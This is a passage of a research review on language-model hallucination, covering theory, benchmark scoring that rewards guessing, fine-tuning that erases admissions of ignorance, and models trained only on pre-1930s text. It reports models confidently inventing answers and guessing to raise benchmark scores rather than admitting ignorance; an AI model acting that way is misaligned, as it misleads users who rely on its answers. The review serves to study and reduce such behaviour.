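Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that in the 2024 framework a model almost certainly can't say new things and avoid errors, even if it gives up calibration. They call a model innovative if it gives any probability to statements outside its corpus. Suppose that at most 1,000 statements are true and a million plausible statements are missing from the corpus. Then, with at least 99.9% probability, an innovative model will sometimes produce a falsehood. With 99% probability, at least 90% of what it says beyond the corpus is false. If it spreads its guesses widely, most are false because false statements are so numerous, and if it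 concentrates them on a few statements, it has no way to choose the right ones. More training data doesn't help as long as the model keeps innovating.

This result depends on the 2024 paper's assumption that every statement missing from the corpus is equally likely to be true. The assumption is false for most archives. If letters place the merchant in Bristol on 3 March and 5 March, he was probably there on 4 March too. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop the assumption for this sort of reason. They add a "frontier" of statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each frontier statement has an even chance of being true, a model that generates them will produce, on average, one correct new statement for every false one.

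In their theory, the share of once-only facts limits the correct new statements as well as the false ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They checked the proposals against results from after the models' knowledge cut-offs. Models trained on sets with more once-only facts consistently made more correct proposals. An archivist who reduces the share of once-only facts to prevent invented answers may therefore also lose some good inferences.

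Limited memory may also rule out the copying strategy. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) study a closed world in which the training data is perfect and the model only has to remember which statements are facts, conditions about as favourable as a bounded corpus can offer. They prove that if a model has too little capacity to store everything, the most efficient use of its memory is to be highly confident about some non-facts as well, rather than to abstain or forget. They compare this to a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item is on a list, which saves space by accepting a few items that are not. This is unlikely to matter much for a model with billions of parameters trained on one person's letters, but it could for a small model trained on all the books of a century.

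Models can also invent answers when they have the relevant knowledge. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions, each describing a scientist in terms that fit two candidates and then adding a fact that ruled one of them out. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist in between 2.5% and 37% of cases. In many of these cases, the model gave the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately. Hu and colleagues blame strong associations from pretraining, which can override a detail in the question. Narrow models could have the same problem with questions their corpus answers. If nearly all of the merchant's letters about indigo mention one supplier, a model may name him even when asked about a shipment that came from someone else.

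### Why grading rewards guessing

Further training after pretraining could stop a model from inventing answers, but the usual tests encourage guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention. A model with even a 1-in-365 chance of guessing a birthday correctly gains an average of 1/365 of a point by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a test, whatever probability the model assigns to each answer being right.

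"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which has another model grade responses on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some issues, which may include hallucinations. An admission of ignorance could therefore score lower than an invented answer.

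The remedy they propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold t, the matching penalty is:

penalty = t ÷ (1 − t)

With a threshold of 75%, each wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, which would match a threshold of 67%. The *Nature* version has 3.) If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. If the chance is 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain, which scores 0. The next table gives the expected score from answering under different penalties.

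| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues tested how much stated scoring rules matter by rerunning the small GPT-5 model and o4-mini on SimpleQA. With no mention of scoring, the small GPT-5 abstained on 63% of the questions and answered 16.0% correctly, compared with 20.6% for o4-mini. When the instructions said that only correct answers would earn credit, the small GPT-5 abstained on 1.5%. Its share of correct answers rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 21% to 77%. The model's knowledge was the same in both runs, so the added instruction was enough to remove nearly all of its abstentions.

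In another experiment, four leading models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. But when each wrong answer lost one point, the method raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. Telling the models the penalty was not enough to make them cautious. When each wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the double check and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

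The authors acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model that abstains well under stated penalties might still guess in ordinary use. The incentive to guess also applies to narrow models. Someone who builds a model of the merchant's letters will probably test it on questions that the letters answer, and count the correct answers. Guessing can only raise the score on such a test, and the test won't reveal what the model invents about the lost months.

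## Fine-tuning on a bounded corpus: does the model learn where the corpus ends?

Someone who fine-tunes a general model on an archive presumably wants it to learn what the archive contains and still admit ignorance about other things it doesn't know. In most fine-tuning experiments, researchers teach a model new facts and then count how many of its old facts it still gets right. This can show that the training does damage, but not whether the model will decline a question about a letter missing from the archive. To test that, researchers would have to ask one model the same unanswerable questions before and after tuning it on a small collection, and only one study comes close to doing this.

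### What new facts do to old ones

Gekhman and colleagues first tested what a model already knew. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, before any instruction tuning, and short questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 more answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers to sort each question into one of four categories.

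| Category | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

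They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions that were equal in size but differed in their share of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on separate questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Stopping there made the unknown facts harmless, and leaving them out of the training set hardly changed the result. After 50 passes the model had learned every example and was less accurate, and the loss grew with the share of unknown facts. A simple formula fits the results well:

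accuracy on test questions (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the whole training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by 0.5 × 8.3, or about 4 points. Accuracy actually fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

A private archive is closest to the worst case, in which every training example is new to the model. In that case, the model's accuracy on its best-known facts was 95.6% at the early stopping point but fell to 55.8% once it had learned all the examples. Early stopping therefore doesn't help an archive's owner much, because training would end before the model had learned the archive.

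Gekhman and colleagues tested one model, but the same effect has since appeared in others. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, repeats the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. In *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025), Gemma 3 4B answered 16.7% of 7,839 questions correctly before tuning for factual recall, and 8.5% afterwards.

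*How do language models learn facts?*, by Zucchet and colleagues, tracks how fine-tuning damages what a model already knows. They trained a very small model, with 44 million parameters, on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and home city. When they then fine-tuned the model on new people, its recall of the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing old biographies back into the training, which researchers call replay, reduced how much the model had forgotten by the end but did not prevent the initial drop.

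But in another run, Zucchet and colleagues tuned a model on people who had already appeared, though rarely, in its original corpus, and its accuracy about them rose from around 50% to nearly 70% without the rapid collapse. So the harm seems to come from the facts being new. A much simpler network that only matched keys to values forgot in a similar way, which suggests that new facts corrupt the stored associations between names and details.

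Replay is of limited use to an archive's owner, who usually doesn't have the general model's pretraining text. Kaplan and colleagues instead used self-distillation, which penalises the model during tuning if its outputs move away from those of a frozen earlier copy. This cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. They also tried updating only the attention layers, which determine which earlier words the model draws on. This preserved the old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones, which would defeat the purpose of tuning on an archive. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) proposes a lighter remedy, adding a small number of already known facts late in training, and reports that this reduces hallucination.

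### A habit of guessing or a clash of names

Schulman and Goldberg predicted that training on unknown facts would teach a model to answer without knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues found some support for this. They excluded seven types of question from training, and accuracy on these also fell as the model learned unknown facts. For example, fine-tuning on a place's location could make the model wrong about who founded an unrelated company. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to give answers that had no basis in what it knew.

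Kaplan and colleagues argue for a different cause, interference between similar names. They taught Qwen 2.5 the countries of invented places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A habit of guessing should form equally in both cases, since the model had no basis for its answer in either. But with a million new facts, the name-like places cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the random identifiers by no more than 4.

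Their explanation treats the model's memory as a store in which each name points to an answer. One training step on a new fact then also shifts the old facts:

shift toward a wrong answer for an old name = η × a × ρ

Here η is the learning rate, a is how strongly the step favors that answer, and ρ is the overlap between the model's internal representations of the new name and the old one. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece pushes Milan slightly toward Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. Intermediate cases fit this account. When Kaplan and colleagues compared four kinds of name with 10,000 new facts, the loss rose with the names' average similarity to real cities. Similarities of 0.45, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71 gave losses of 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, respectively.

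This is good evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting. It also suggests that an archive full of ordinary surnames and towns will do more harm than a manual full of part numbers. But it doesn't show that the model is still as likely to admit ignorance after tuning. The model may have learned to guess only about things with strange identifiers, and all the test questions concerned facts it had known before tuning. Interference could cause a model to lose old facts while something else causes it to stop admitting ignorance.

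### How well the new facts stick

A model tuned on a small collection may have learned less than its test answers suggest. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, on 1,260 questions and answers about the company Lamini's software library. GPT-4 graded about 82% of its test answers as correct, but most of the test questions closely resembled ones in the training set.

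The researchers then picked 39 function and parameter names from the documentation. For 23 of them, such as cancel_job, a reader could guess the purpose from the name. The other 16, such as test_cache, were less obvious. The tuned model correctly described 20 of the 23 guessable names but only 3 of the other 16. For each name it had described correctly, the researchers described a task and asked which function performs it. The model found 9 of the 20 guessable names and none of the 3 others. When asked to choose the right name from several similar ones, it was correct for only 1 of the 9. It had apparently guessed what most of the functions did from their names.

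The score of zero on uncommon names comes from only three items, and the training set covered them, so the model failed to learn the corpus rather than failing to recognise where it ends. Porwal and colleagues also did not report the untuned model's results on these tests or count admissions of ignorance. Still, someone who tried the tuned model on a few familiar questions would trust it far too much.

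About 38% of the answers were correct but contained details not in the expected answers, which Porwal and colleagues attribute to pretraining. In one case, the model added general remarks about the cost of fine-tuning to an answer about Lamini's own models. A reader can't tell which parts come from the documentation. Some additions were false. According to one expected answer, Lamini works mainly with text and might need other tools to process video, but the model answered that Lamini could train on text, audio and video.

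### What the model falls back on

Kang and colleagues tested their idea of the blind guess by changing only the unfamiliar examples in the training set. One test used Llama 2 7B and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. In the first training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. Both tuned models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

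They also tuned models on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, with three versions of the training answers.

| Answers in the training set | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, true answers for the rest | More admissions of ignorance |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, on random questions | Admissions at about the same rate throughout |

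The last version, a control, contained as many admissions of ignorance as the second, but the model did not learn to use them where they were needed. In the version of the paper published in 2025, Kang and colleagues report further experiments with another model, Mistral 7B, that support the same conclusion.

A model fine-tuned on a corpus that states everything confidently will very likely sound just as confident when it is guessing. Kang and colleagues found that a model tuned on detailed biographies of little-known people wrote detailed biographies with invented facts, while one tuned on single-sentence descriptions wrote shorter answers with fewer errors. The same should apply to models tuned to write as one particular person.

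Training on an author who admits ignorance more often might not help much. Remarks such as "I forget what I gave for it" reflect gaps in the merchant's memory, not in the model's knowledge, so they are like the randomly placed admissions in the control. The model might learn to produce such remarks even about prices that are in the letters.

### Asking the same questions before and after

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*. They fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three small collections of questions and answers: one on 20 invented contracts, one on 200 invented authors, and one on news from the first half of 2025, after the models' knowledge ended. They then asked the tuned models 187 questions about made-up things, such as the rules of "the imaginary sport ftszeqohwq". Before tuning, they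 had checked that the models admitted ignorance on such questions.

The table gives the share of the 187 questions on which human judges found a proper admission of ignorance after tuning. Each cell lists Llama's figure first, then Qwen's.

| Method of tuning | Contracts | Authors | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating all parameters | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| LoRA (training small added matrices instead) | 0% / 5% | 13% / 15% | 0% / 6% |
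| Mixing in unanswerable questions with admissions as answers | 81% / 64% | 49% / 73% | 65% / 78% |
| SEAT | 95% / 100% | 98% / 99% | 98% / 100% |

Ordinary tuning on a few hundred or a few thousand examples removed nearly all admissions of ignorance. The judges followed strict rules and did not count a generic "I don't know", but a search for common phrases that admit ignorance also found none after full tuning.

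The invented answers closely resemble the blind guesses that Kang and colleagues describe. When asked for the delivery address in a contract between two fictitious companies that was not in the training set, Llama initially said it had no access to the contract and asked for more details. After full tuning, it answered "953 Aupudl Street". Another address in the same collection of contracts is "941 Tncnje Way", so the model had evidently learned what an address should look like. The problem also spread beyond contracts. Kevin Farrell announced the death of Pope Francis on 21 April 2025. When asked whose death Farrell had announced that day, the untuned model said it wasn't aware of any such announcement, but after full tuning on the contracts it answered, "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

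These stark results came from harsh training conditions. Shen and colleagues trained the models until they could reproduce the new answers almost perfectly, and the ordinary training sets contained only questions that had answers. Training only on such questions may well teach a model that every question has an answer. Tuning on the running text of letters, without questions, might cause less damage or a different kind. The table also omits the untuned models, so the exact size of the fall is unknown.

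Other before-and-after comparisons look at general training rather than training on a bounded corpus. *AbstentionBench* reports that extra training in reasoning makes models more accurate but worse at abstaining. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than the same models before instruction tuning, under all three methods of asking for their confidence. So large and varied training can also make a model less aware of its limits, although the developers of the Llama and Qwen models had clearly taught them some abstention before Shen and colleagues removed it.

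### Signs of uncertainty inside the model

A model that always gives an answer may still be less sure of some answers than others. Zucchet and colleagues could measure this precisely because they knew everything their small model had read. They tested it on 16,000 invented people who were absent from its corpus. The best it could do for these people was to predict each detail in proportion to how common it was overall. If there were four equally common employers, a well-calibrated model would give each a probability of 25%, for an average loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. A model that put 97% on one employer and 1% on each of the others would have a much worse average loss, about 3.46.

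Shortly after the model began to learn facts about individuals, its loss on people outside its corpus rose above the level expected of a well-calibrated model, a sign of overconfidence. On average, though, the model was less confident about these people than about those in its corpus. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that it should be possible to detect hallucinations about such people to some extent.

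This is one of the more hopeful results for narrow models. Zucchet and colleagues had in effect built a tiny corpus-only model, and its probabilities partly reflected where its corpus ended. It couldn't express this in words, because every biography in its training text gave every detail. A program that read the probabilities could have withheld the least certain answers, but the results are averages over thousands of people, so they don't show how many individual answers such a program would get wrong. Zucchet and colleagues also suggest that the gap may narrow as a model of fixed size learns about more people, because their names become harder to tell apart.

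Fine-tuning may also blur a model's internal distinction between what it knows and what it does not. Shen and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B's internal activity fell into separate groups for questions about familiar facts and questions about invented things. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, its activity on questions about familiar facts and the contracts was indistinguishable from its activity on questions about invented authors it had never seen.

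### Training on what the model knows

The simplest way to restore abstention is to change the answers to unfamiliar training questions. Gekhman and colleagues replaced every unknown answer in their half-known, half-unknown set with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. When trained on the original answers, it attempted every question and got 43.0% right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43.0% to about 36%, while wrong answers fell from 57.0% to about 22%. Accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8% after 50 passes, so the damage from long training largely disappeared.

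These labels have to match what the model being tuned can answer correctly. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an earlier Meta model, on two sets of TriviaQA labels. In the first set, the label was the correct answer if that model had already answered the question correctly, and "I don't know" if it had not. The second set was made the same way from the answers of the larger 13-billion-parameter version. The small model gave 125% more wrong answers with the larger model's labels than with its own, on average over five stages of training.

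That figure somewhat exaggerates the harm. At the last stage, wrong answers rose by 708, from 426 to 1,134 out of 17,524, but correct answers rose by 861, from 6,614 to 7,475. In total, the model answered 1,569 more questions. The larger model's labels included fewer admissions of ignorance, so the small model may simply have learned to abstain less often. Wee and Baghdadi did not run a control with equal numbers of admissions, as Kang and colleagues did. Even so, the additional answers were much less reliable than the model's earlier ones.

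In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to long answers, which may mix familiar and unfamiliar claims. They used 3,468 examples from a general collection of conversations. For each factual claim in an example answer, they asked the base model five questions and took two responses to each. They kept the claim only if at least two questions produced a supporting response and at most two produced a contradicting one. Another model then rewrote the answers without the rejected claims.

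Qwen 3 4B was tuned separately on the original and the rewritten answers, then asked for biographies of 500 people. With the original answers, the model declined 4 requests, and Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the claims in the biographies it wrote. With the rewritten answers, it declined 252 requests, almost all about people on whom the ordinary model had hallucinated. The share of supported claims rose to 56.2%, but their number fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Some of the rewritten answers may themselves have been refusals, which could account for part of the change.

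All of these methods remove or relabel facts the model doesn't know. That makes sense for teaching a general model to hold a conversation, but an archive consists largely of such facts. Replacing them with "I don't know" would train the model to deny knowledge of the letters its owner wanted it to learn. The owner would have to keep the archive's answers and add questions the archive can't answer. Shen and colleagues tried something similar by mixing in unanswerable questions, which restored admissions of ignorance on 49% to 81% of the test questions.

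Their own method, SEAT, worked better and comes closest to teaching a model where a corpus ends. It freezes 80% of the parameters during tuning. It also makes copies of the training questions with invented names in place of the real ones, and penalises the model if its responses to these copies differ from those of the untuned model. For Llama tuned on the contracts, freezing alone preserved admissions of ignorance on 81% of the test questions, the copies alone on 63%, and both together on 95%. The tuned models still answered well-known factual questions correctly about 99% of the time, so they hadn't just become reluctant to answer. However, the judges were sometimes generous, and accepted a long reply about how companies usually decide on shipping as an admission of ignorance.

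SEAT also relies on unfamiliar names to signal that a question falls outside the corpus. Many questions about an archive contain only familiar names, such as the one about the price of indigo in a month whose records are lost. Shen and colleagues did not test such questions, and a model that has learned to be cautious about unfamiliar names might still invent a price.

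## Models trained only on historical text and asked about later events

A general model tuned on an archive keeps what it learned from the web, so it's hard to tell which inventions come from the tuning and which the model would have made anyway. A model trained from scratch on old text avoids this problem. Its developers meant to exclude everything after a set date, so most questions about later events fall outside its corpus, and researchers can easily write thousands of them from a history book.

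### Three models and how they learned to converse

| | Ranke-4B | talkie-1930 | TypewriterLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4 billion | 13 billion | 7.24 billion |
| Training text | 80 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens | 54 billion tokens |
| Cutoff | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | End of 1930 | 1913 |
| Conversation training | Texts from before the cutoff | Old reference books, then modern models | Answers from old books |

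iamwil writes in *History-LLMs Project* that Ranke-4B uses the architecture of Qwen3, a modern model, and draws its training text from a dated collection of 600 billion tokens. Göttlich and colleagues write that they used only texts from before each cutoff for both pretraining and fine-tuning.

Levine and colleagues began talkie's chat training with requests and responses made from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had talkie answer prompts written for the next stage and trained it to favor the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged better. Sonnet's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

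Luo and colleagues made two chat versions of TypewriterLM. One learned from 1,030 examples, including 30 dialogues from sources such as Lucian, Dickens and parliamentary debates. The other learned from 287,860 question-and-answer pairs. Each answer came from an old book, and the 1913 model, after some tuning, wrote a question to fit it. This method keeps modern prose out of the answers. But if every question is written to fit an existing answer, the training data contains very few unanswerable questions. Shen and colleagues found that tuning only on answerable questions removed nearly all admissions of ignorance.

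### Recorded answers

When asked about Adolf Hitler, the 1913 version of Ranke-4B answered that he was a philosopher born in Darmstadt in 1860. Hitler was unknown in 1913, so the model had almost certainly read nothing about him. Its answer resembles the blind guesses that Kang and colleagues describe. Entries for people with German names in old reference books tend to list a profession, a German birthplace and a nineteenth-century birth date, and the model supplied all three.

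Talkie's best-known answers are forecasts. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie described a 2026 in which Europe has a billion inhabitants and steamships cross from London to New York in ten days. Talkie also called a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but listed possible flashpoints, including China and Japan. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports a user's test in which talkie predicted another world war in 1936. A wrong forecast isn't a hallucination if the user asked for a forecast, and talkie sensibly hedged its first answer about war. Questions that treat a later event or person as settled fact, like the one about Hitler, are a better test of honesty.

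Talkie also invents things about the period its training data covers. Gizmodo's *Talkie Is a ‘Vintage LLM’ Trained on Pre-1930 Data* reports that the model described an 1882 cricket match between England and Australia that never took place. When asked about the famous match the two sides did play that year, it gave wrong scores and at least one made-up player. A false answer about 1940 may therefore have little to do with the training cutoff.

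None of these answers is a plain admission of ignorance. But journalists and users tend to publish the amusing answers, so these examples don't show how often the models admit ignorance.

### Doubt in the probabilities but not in the prose

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) counted how often a model admitted not knowing something in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*. They trained the model, which has 318 million parameters, on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language Chinese authors used until the early twentieth century, and gave it no chat training.

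They first tested whether the model's probabilities separated real from invented history, using three sets of 92 openings. One set described real events, and another described invented ones, such as an emperor ordering General Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire. The third added an invention to a real event, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination, as he did in 1057, and presenting the art of flying. Perplexity, which doubles with each extra bit of surprisal per token, averaged 31 for the real openings, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixed ones.

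Chen and colleagues then had the model answer questions repeatedly and counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of". These appeared in 8.3% of answers on familiar subjects and 3.5% on unfamiliar ones, whereas an honest speaker would use them more often on unfamiliar subjects. They trace this to a convention of the old texts, in which an official declares that "this foolish minister does not know" and then gives a detailed answer. The model had learned the formula along with the settings in which it appears. This fits Kalai and colleagues' theory, in which a pretrained model's output contains admissions of ignorance about as often as its training text does.

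The gap between 8.3% and 3.5% is weak evidence, since it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run and a crude count of phrases. But Chen and colleagues also tested seven English and Japanese models without chat training, and none expressed significantly more doubt on unfamiliar subjects. A program that read the models' probabilities might detect some of the invented content, but a person reading the text would see no sign that it was invented.

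When asked what Bitcoin is, the Classical Chinese model wrote about the jade that feudal lords presented at court. The Chinese word for Bitcoin ends in a character that now means "coin" but in ancient texts means a ceremonial gift. The model seems to have recognised only that character and continued from its older meaning. This gives some support to the view that a narrow model lacks the knowledge to recognise an unfamiliar question.

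### TypewriterLM's test on historical events

Luo and colleagues ran the largest test of chat-trained historical models, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries. For each event, they measured each model's surprisal on a sentence giving the event and its year. They also asked the model whether it knew of the event and, if so, what it was and when it happened.

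They dropped events whose descriptions contained a year and kept only those that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern Google model, could answer questions about. This left 1,744 events. The same Gemini model then judged the answers. The strict rule required the right year and some correct detail beyond the description in the question, while the relaxed rule required only the detail. A correct answer about an event before the cutoff counts as recall, and one about a later event counts as leakage.

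In the table, surprisal is in bits per byte, and the recall and leakage columns give the strict figure first, then the relaxed one. Mr. Chatterbox, TimeCapsuleLLM and GPT-1900 are smaller historical models, and Llama 3.1 8B is the modern comparison.

| Model | Cutoff | Surprisal before / after | Ratio | Recall | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 / 1.96 | 1.19 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
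| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.67 / 2.25 | 1.35 | 0.2% / 1.2% | 0.0% / 0.1% |
| GPT-1900, chat | 1900 | 1.54 / 2.19 | 1.42 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM, untuned | 1913 | 1.24 / 1.60 | 1.30 | 0.9% / 6.1% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 1913 | 1.96 / 2.54 | 1.30 | 3.6% / 20.5% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 1913 | 1.23 / 1.62 | 1.32 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
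| talkie, untuned | 1930 | 1.14 / 1.61 | 1.41 | 2.9% / 8.8% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| talkie, chat | 1930 | 1.32 / 1.87 | 1.42 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2023 | 0.86 / 1.21 | 1.42 | – | – |

For the untuned TypewriterLM, surprisal rises by 0.37 bits per byte for events after 1913. Over a 50-byte sentence, that is about 18 bits, so a sentence about the average later event is roughly 360,000 times less probable under the model than one of the same length about an earlier event.

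Llama's ratio is as high as talkie's, although Llama is a general model. The ratio compares events before and after Llama's 2023 cutoff, and it is very uncertain because only 38 events fall after that date. Llama's surprisal stays fairly flat across the three centuries before its cutoff, while the historical models' surprisal starts to climb around their cutoffs. Both kinds of model seem to assign lower probabilities to events they haven't read about, and the ratios give no reason to think that a corpus-only model is better at this.

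The recall test comes closer to measuring honesty, but it doesn't separate admitted ignorance from invention. Under the relaxed instructions, the judge gives zero to an answer that is vague, wrong or hallucinated, or that only repeats the description. "I have never heard of it" also gets zero, because it contains no correct detail. The TypewriterLM version trained on 287,860 examples scored zero on about 1,161 of the 1,168 events after its cutoff. The leakage figure would be the same whether the model had admitted ignorance every time or invented a story every time. It also scored zero on about 460 of the 576 events before its cutoff. Judging the same answers again with a prompt that sorts them into abstentions, premise denials and inventions would show how often the model gave each.

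### What a rise in surprisal measures

Surprisal past a cutoff reflects several things besides missing facts, including unfamiliar vocabulary. The largest Polish model in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained on text up to 1918, had surprisal about 3.1 bits per byte higher on later words than on period words in matching sentences. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap. Part of the rise for TypewriterLM and talkie must also come from words absent from their training text. Talkie's surprisal on nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times* rises most for the 1950s and 1960s and then levels off, so it doesn't track distance from the cutoff very well.

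*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) trained a model with 983 million parameters on Chinese books written before 1840. It then tested the model on court annals covering 1645 to 1911, which historians compiled in the twentieth century. The paper measured surprisal, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability, and divided it by a modern model's surprisal to cancel out differences in the difficulty of the text. This relative surprisal was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840, which the training books did not cover, as for events up to 1820. For four modern models, the same ratio was between 0.99 and 1.01.

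But the rise began before 1840. The court chronicles in the corpus end in 1820, because officials did not compile those for the next reign until 1856. In a controlled comparison, Liu trained two smaller models on the same corpus but added later court records and some later books to one model's training text, making it 2.7% longer. The added text reduced the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models began to diverge in the 1820s, when the added records begin. Surprisal therefore depends on the sources in a model's training text rather than its nominal cutoff date. A gap in the middle of a corpus also raises surprisal. An earlier version of the larger corpus accidentally left out the court records for 1821 to 1861. The model Liu trained on that version had 5–10% higher surprisal for the 1820s to 1850s than the model trained on the complete version, and was within 3% of it in every other decade.

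### Leakage and half-knowledge

A model's cutoff is reliable only if its training documents are dated correctly. Liu's first attempt used software that assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. It filed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, under the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting model had an intended cutoff of 1840, but when given the Qing emperors' reign names in order, it correctly continued with the one that began in 1851. Liu's second attempt was much stricter, but one medical classic in the corpus still contained 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor, and none of Liu's tests of the finished model would detect them.

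English corpora have similar problems. TypewriterLM correctly dated the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918. Luo and colleagues traced this to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which the library catalogue dates to 1882, the serial's first year. An earlier version of the model had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a congressional journal that began in 1789. Göttlich wrote in an online exchange that the Ranke-4B team drops documents with doubtful dates, uses the latest date when a document has several, and checks during training that the model isn't learning later facts (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025).

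Searching for modern words or dates doesn't fully solve the problem of leakage. *Wieszcz-XIX* found genuine documents from before 1918 that mention later years, such as a 1908 loan with repayments until 1968. Levine and colleagues found that modern software for transcribing scanned pages tends to insert modern facts into old texts, which can add more leakage.

The leakage rates in Luo and colleagues' test are below 1%, but even a small leak can produce half-knowledge. Asked about the American president in 1936, an earlier, smaller version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt but dated two of his laws, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act, to 1935 instead of 1933. This fits the argument from half-knowledge, in which a few stray facts let a model start an answer but not finish it correctly. However, a single answer can't show that the leak caused the errors,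 since talkie also invents things about cricket in 1882.

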